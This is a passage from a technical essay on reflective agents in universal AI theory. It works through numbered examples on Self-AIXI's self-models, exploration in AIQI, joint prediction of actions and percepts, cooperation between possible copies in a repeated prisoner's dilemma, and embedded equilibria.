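A small example shows why a condition like this is needed. In each round, an agent at the bottom of a ladder can stay, for a reward of 1/2, or climb one step, for a reward of 0. From that step, it can climb again, for a reward of 1 in that round and every later one, or turn back, for a reward of 0 forever. The agent knows these rules, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If we scale values so that a reward of x in every round is worth x, climbing twice is worth 0.9 and staying forever is worth 0.5.

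Suppose the agent's self-model contains two strategies. S, with weight 0.9, always stays at the bottom but would climb again if it were one step up. R, with weight 0.1, tosses a fair coin in every round.

S gives climbing from the bottom probability 0, so if the agent climbed, it would have to discard S and conclude that it was following R. R completes the climb half the time, so climbing seems worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. Staying seems worth about 0.498, so the agent stays. Staying raises the weight of S, and the agent stays in every later round too.

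S describes the agent correctly, even one step up, where the agent would see that climbing is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. The true strategy has a weight of 0.9 in the self-model from the start, and the self-model's predictions of the agent's actions keep getting more accurate. The agent still gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.9, because it discards the true strategy exactly when it considers climbing.

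Planning two rounds ahead would solve this problem, since the agent would choose its second action instead of predicting it. But that agent would fail in the same way on a ladder with three steps.

The example also shows why a remark by Wyeth and colleagues about the original paper matters. One of the paper's formulas calculates an action's value using weights that have not been updated on that action. They point out that an agent using it would reason causally, not evidentially, about its current action. They think the formula is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

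With this causal formula, the agent would keep the probability of S at 0.9 while considering the climb. Climbing would be worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.855, so the agent would climb. But the causal formula is not always better. Suppose S would turn back one step up, and R always climbs. The evidential agent would conclude from climbing that it was following R and value the climb at 0.9. The causal agent would value it at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and stay.

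### Random exploration

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the unproved condition by adding random exploration. With probability 1 − τ, its version of Self-AIXI takes the action that looks best. Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random.

Suppose τ is 0.1 on the ladder, and S now includes this exploration. S climbs from the bottom with probability 0.05, so a climb no longer rules it out. After one climb, its weight is

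0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

S also completes the climb with probability 0.95. Climbing is now worth about 0.64 and staying about 0.60, so the agent climbs.

The general result requires the true environment to be in the class that ξ covers, and the exploring agent's strategy to be in the class that ζ covers. With a reflective oracle, both conditions can hold. The agent is then asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1, its value eventually stays within about ε of the best available. The argument gives ε = 2τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 if τ is 0.001 and γ is 0.9.

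The proof works because exploration makes every deviation possible. If there are two actions, the agent follows any given sequence of n actions with probability at least (τ/2)ⁿ. Since its forecasts of its actual future become accurate, its forecasts of what follows each short deviation must also become accurate. The agent therefore learns the true value of each single change to its behaviour. The remaining shortfall comes from exploration and from deviations too distant to matter.

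Like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, this one does not protect the agent from traps.

Kim and Lee mainly study an agent called AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It predicts its future reward directly from the history and the action it is considering. AIQI does not know the reward over the next H rounds until they have passed, so it uses N separate predictors, each learning from the outcome of every Nth round. When γ is 0.9, AIQI comes within 0.1 of optimal if it looks 66 rounds ahead, rounds its totals down to the nearest thousandth, uses 104 predictors and explores once in a thousand rounds.

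AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because its rewards depend on its own later actions. Its predictors must cover the true distribution of those rewards, and a reflective oracle again provides a suitable class. If AIQI has only observed another strategy, however, it learns the value of taking each action and then following that strategy. Kim and Lee prove that it can then fail to approach optimal play in cases where AIXI would succeed.

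### Predicting actions and percepts together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself, ζ, separate from its beliefs about the environment, ξ. It updates only ζ after an action and only ξ after a percept. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, this separation discards useful information, because the agent's action is evidence of what the copy will do.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google replace the two models with one. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a probability distribution over whole histories that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's beliefs are a mixture ρ of universes, which it updates on its own actions as well as its percepts.

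For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that another player is an exact copy of it, and otherwise draws the two players' strategies independently from the same prior. If a certain strategy has prior weight 0.01, the universe in which both players use it has weight

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.00208.

If the beliefs were separate, the weight would be only 0.01² = 0.0001. The paper calls the logarithm of the ratio of the actual weight to this one the degree of functional similarity. Here the ratio is 20.8, so its logarithm is about 4.4 bits.

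A positive degree of similarity for a universe lowers the bound on the total prediction error in that universe by the same amount. This does not guarantee better predictions there, because the bound may be loose. But joint beliefs never predict worse, averaged over the agent's prior, than the separate beliefs derived from them. If the degree is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate models.

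Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents are often similar to one another, since they may share an origin or arrive at the same solution to a problem. A preference for simple hypotheses also favours similarity, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits as describing one with two different agents of the same complexity.

The agent chooses an action using the forecasts ρ(e | h, a), where h is the history, a is the action and e is the next percept. Because ρ includes the agent's own behaviour, a can affect this forecast both by causing e and by being evidence about which universe the agent is in. A causal reasoner would keep only the first effect, by updating its beliefs on percepts but not on actions. The paper adopts the evidential version and defines an "embedded best response" as the strategy with the highest expected reward under these forecasts.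 A simpler agent uses ρ's predictions of its own later actions, as Self-AIXI does.

### How the joint agent uses a reflective oracle

The joint agent needs ρ to dominate the true universe, which includes the agent itself, but ordinary Solomonoff induction cannot ensure this. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, called Joint AIXI, and found that its behaviour lies outside its own class of hypotheses. As a result, it can fail to learn from some histories whose actions no program could generate.

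With a reflective oracle, each hypothesis can be a machine that outputs the next action or percept, and the oracle completes the machine's probabilities so that they sum to one. A dominant mixture ρ of these hypotheses belongs to the same class. A machine with the oracle can also play a best response to ρ, so the true universe, which consists of the agent and its environment, belongs to the class whenever the environment does.

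The paper also constructs an alternative to the oracle, called the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it exists.

Their Theorem 3.11 states that if ρ dominates the true universe, its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true ones with probability 1. For an agent that plays an embedded best response, they also require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every finite history and every action positive probability. Otherwise the forecast after some actions would be undefined. A single hypothesis in which everything happens at random meets this requirement.

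The true universe is unusual here because it depends on the agent's prior. A different prior leads to different actions, and so to a different universe for the agent to learn about.

### Cooperation between possible copies

The paper's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same prior. The payoffs are those used earlier, divided by 3. Each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in order to be rewarded later.

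Each agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, it believes that both strategies were drawn independently from a prior over deterministic strategies. Let mₖ be the probability that a strategy drawn from this prior defects in each of the first k rounds when the opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the players are copies is

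c = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

It rises with k, because copies always act alike, while independent players would probably have differed by now.

A copy would take the same action as the agent, while an independent player's action does not depend on the agent's. Cooperating therefore adds c to the probability that the other player cooperates, which raises the agent's expected payoff by 2c/3. Cooperating also lowers that payoff by 1/3, so the agent cooperates when c is above 1/2, or equivalently when α is above mₖ/(1 + mₖ).

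Suppose α is 0.2 and mₖ = 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ, so that 10% of the prior weight is on strategies that never stop defecting. In the first round, an independent player would cooperate with probability 0.45. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, and the agent's expected payoff is 0.37. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, and the agent's expected payoff is 0.57.

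| Round | Probability of being copies | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth round on. If the opponent were instead a device that always defects, the agent would lose 1/3 in round 4. The players' different actions in that round would rule out the copy hypothesis, and the agent would defect from then on.

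The result depends on the prior. If α were above 1/2, the agents would cooperate from the start. If α were at most 1/11, c would never exceed 1/2 and they would defect forever. A causal agent with the same beliefs would always defect, because its own action would not change its forecast of the other player's action.

This example does not need a reflective oracle, because the strategy of defecting for three rounds and then cooperating is simple enough to be in the agents' prior, which gives them a grain of truth. The oracle matters when the agents have a much larger class of hypotheses and we cannot work out their behaviour in advance.

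### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, so the paper introduces two other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player plays an embedded best response to its own beliefs and correctly predicts what happens. In the ε version, the predictions may be wrong by up to ε, but each player must still play an exact embedded best response to its beliefs.

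Theorem 4.12 covers infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions. It assumes that every player's beliefs have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and that every player uses an embedded best response. Then for each ε > 0 there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. If each player's prior beliefs about itself are also separate from its prior beliefs about the others, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

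In more general games, players may see different things, so their later actions can become coordinated through their private histories. The corresponding theorem allows for this coordination, but players can remain wrong about the rewards for actions they never take.

In the second kind, called simply an embedded equilibrium, all players share a distribution q over the universes that the situation allows, instead of each having its own beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently. If a player considers an action that it never takes in the true universe, it uses q to predict what the others would do.

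For example, suppose two players must cooperate with the same probability, and q gives equal weight to the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. If both cooperate, each receives 2/3. Under q, a player that defects faces a cooperator with probability 1/6, so the expected payoff of defecting is 4/9. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection is not, because each player receives 1/3, while the expected payoff of cooperating under q is 5/9.

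Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. Learning players reach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

### Actions that the agent is sure it will not take

A little uncertainty ensures that the agent has a forecast for every action, but the forecast may still be wrong. In the 5-and-10 problem, a simple test of this, an agent can take $5 or $10 and should obviously take the $10.

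Suppose ρ contains two universes. In the first, with weight 0.99, the agent takes the $5, and both sums are real. In the second, with weight 0.01, the agent tosses a coin and the $10 is counterfeit. Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe, so the agent expects the $10 to be worth nothing. It takes the $5, which confirms the first universe. An agent with separate beliefs would still think the $10 was 99% likely to be real and would value it at $9.90.

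*edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* avoids this mistake by describing the whole decision problem, including the agent, as a single program. The agent uses a reflective oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities, and the post proves that such an oracle exists and that the agent takes the $10. The program always pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10, so there is no second universe that could mislead the agent. An agent that has to learn which universe it is in could still be misled.

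When an agent's beliefs converge to certainty about its own action, its forecast conditional on any other action becomes 0 divided by 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines this forecast as the limit of forecasts from slightly uncertain beliefs as the uncertainty goes to zero. For example, suppose each agent in a single prisoner's dilemma assigns probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation and δ to mutual defection. However small δ is, each agent is certain that the other will defect if it does, so both cooperate.

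But the conclusion depends on how δ is divided. Suppose 0.4δ goes to mutual defection and 0.6δ to the case where only this agent defects. The agent then expects 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.73 from defecting, more than the 0.67 from cooperating. Both sets of beliefs predict cooperation almost perfectly, and if the agent always cooperates, no observation can show which is right.

Using a shared distribution q determines the forecast but can produce cooperation between players with no similarity. Suppose q draws the two players' actions independently, and each defects with probability 0.9. If both players actually cooperate, a player considering defection uses q to predict that the other would cooperate with probability only 0.1. Defecting then seems to be worth only 0.4, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. The player knows that the other cooperates, but under the definition, it does not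 use this knowledge when considering an action that the true universe excludes.

Random exploration would let the agents test their forecasts, as it did on the ladder, but it would also end this kind of cooperation. Suppose two agents care only about the current round, explore independently at a fixed rate, and have a grain of truth. Each action has positive probability in every round, so their forecasts conditional on cooperating and on defecting both become accurate. Given the history, the players' actual choices in each round are independent, so the two forecasts approach the same value. Defecting then looks better by about 1/3, and the agents defect except when they explore.

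This agrees with Kim and Lee's result for several AIQI agents, which explore in the same way. If each agent has a grain of truth, they converge to an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, even though each predicts its reward by conditioning on its own action.
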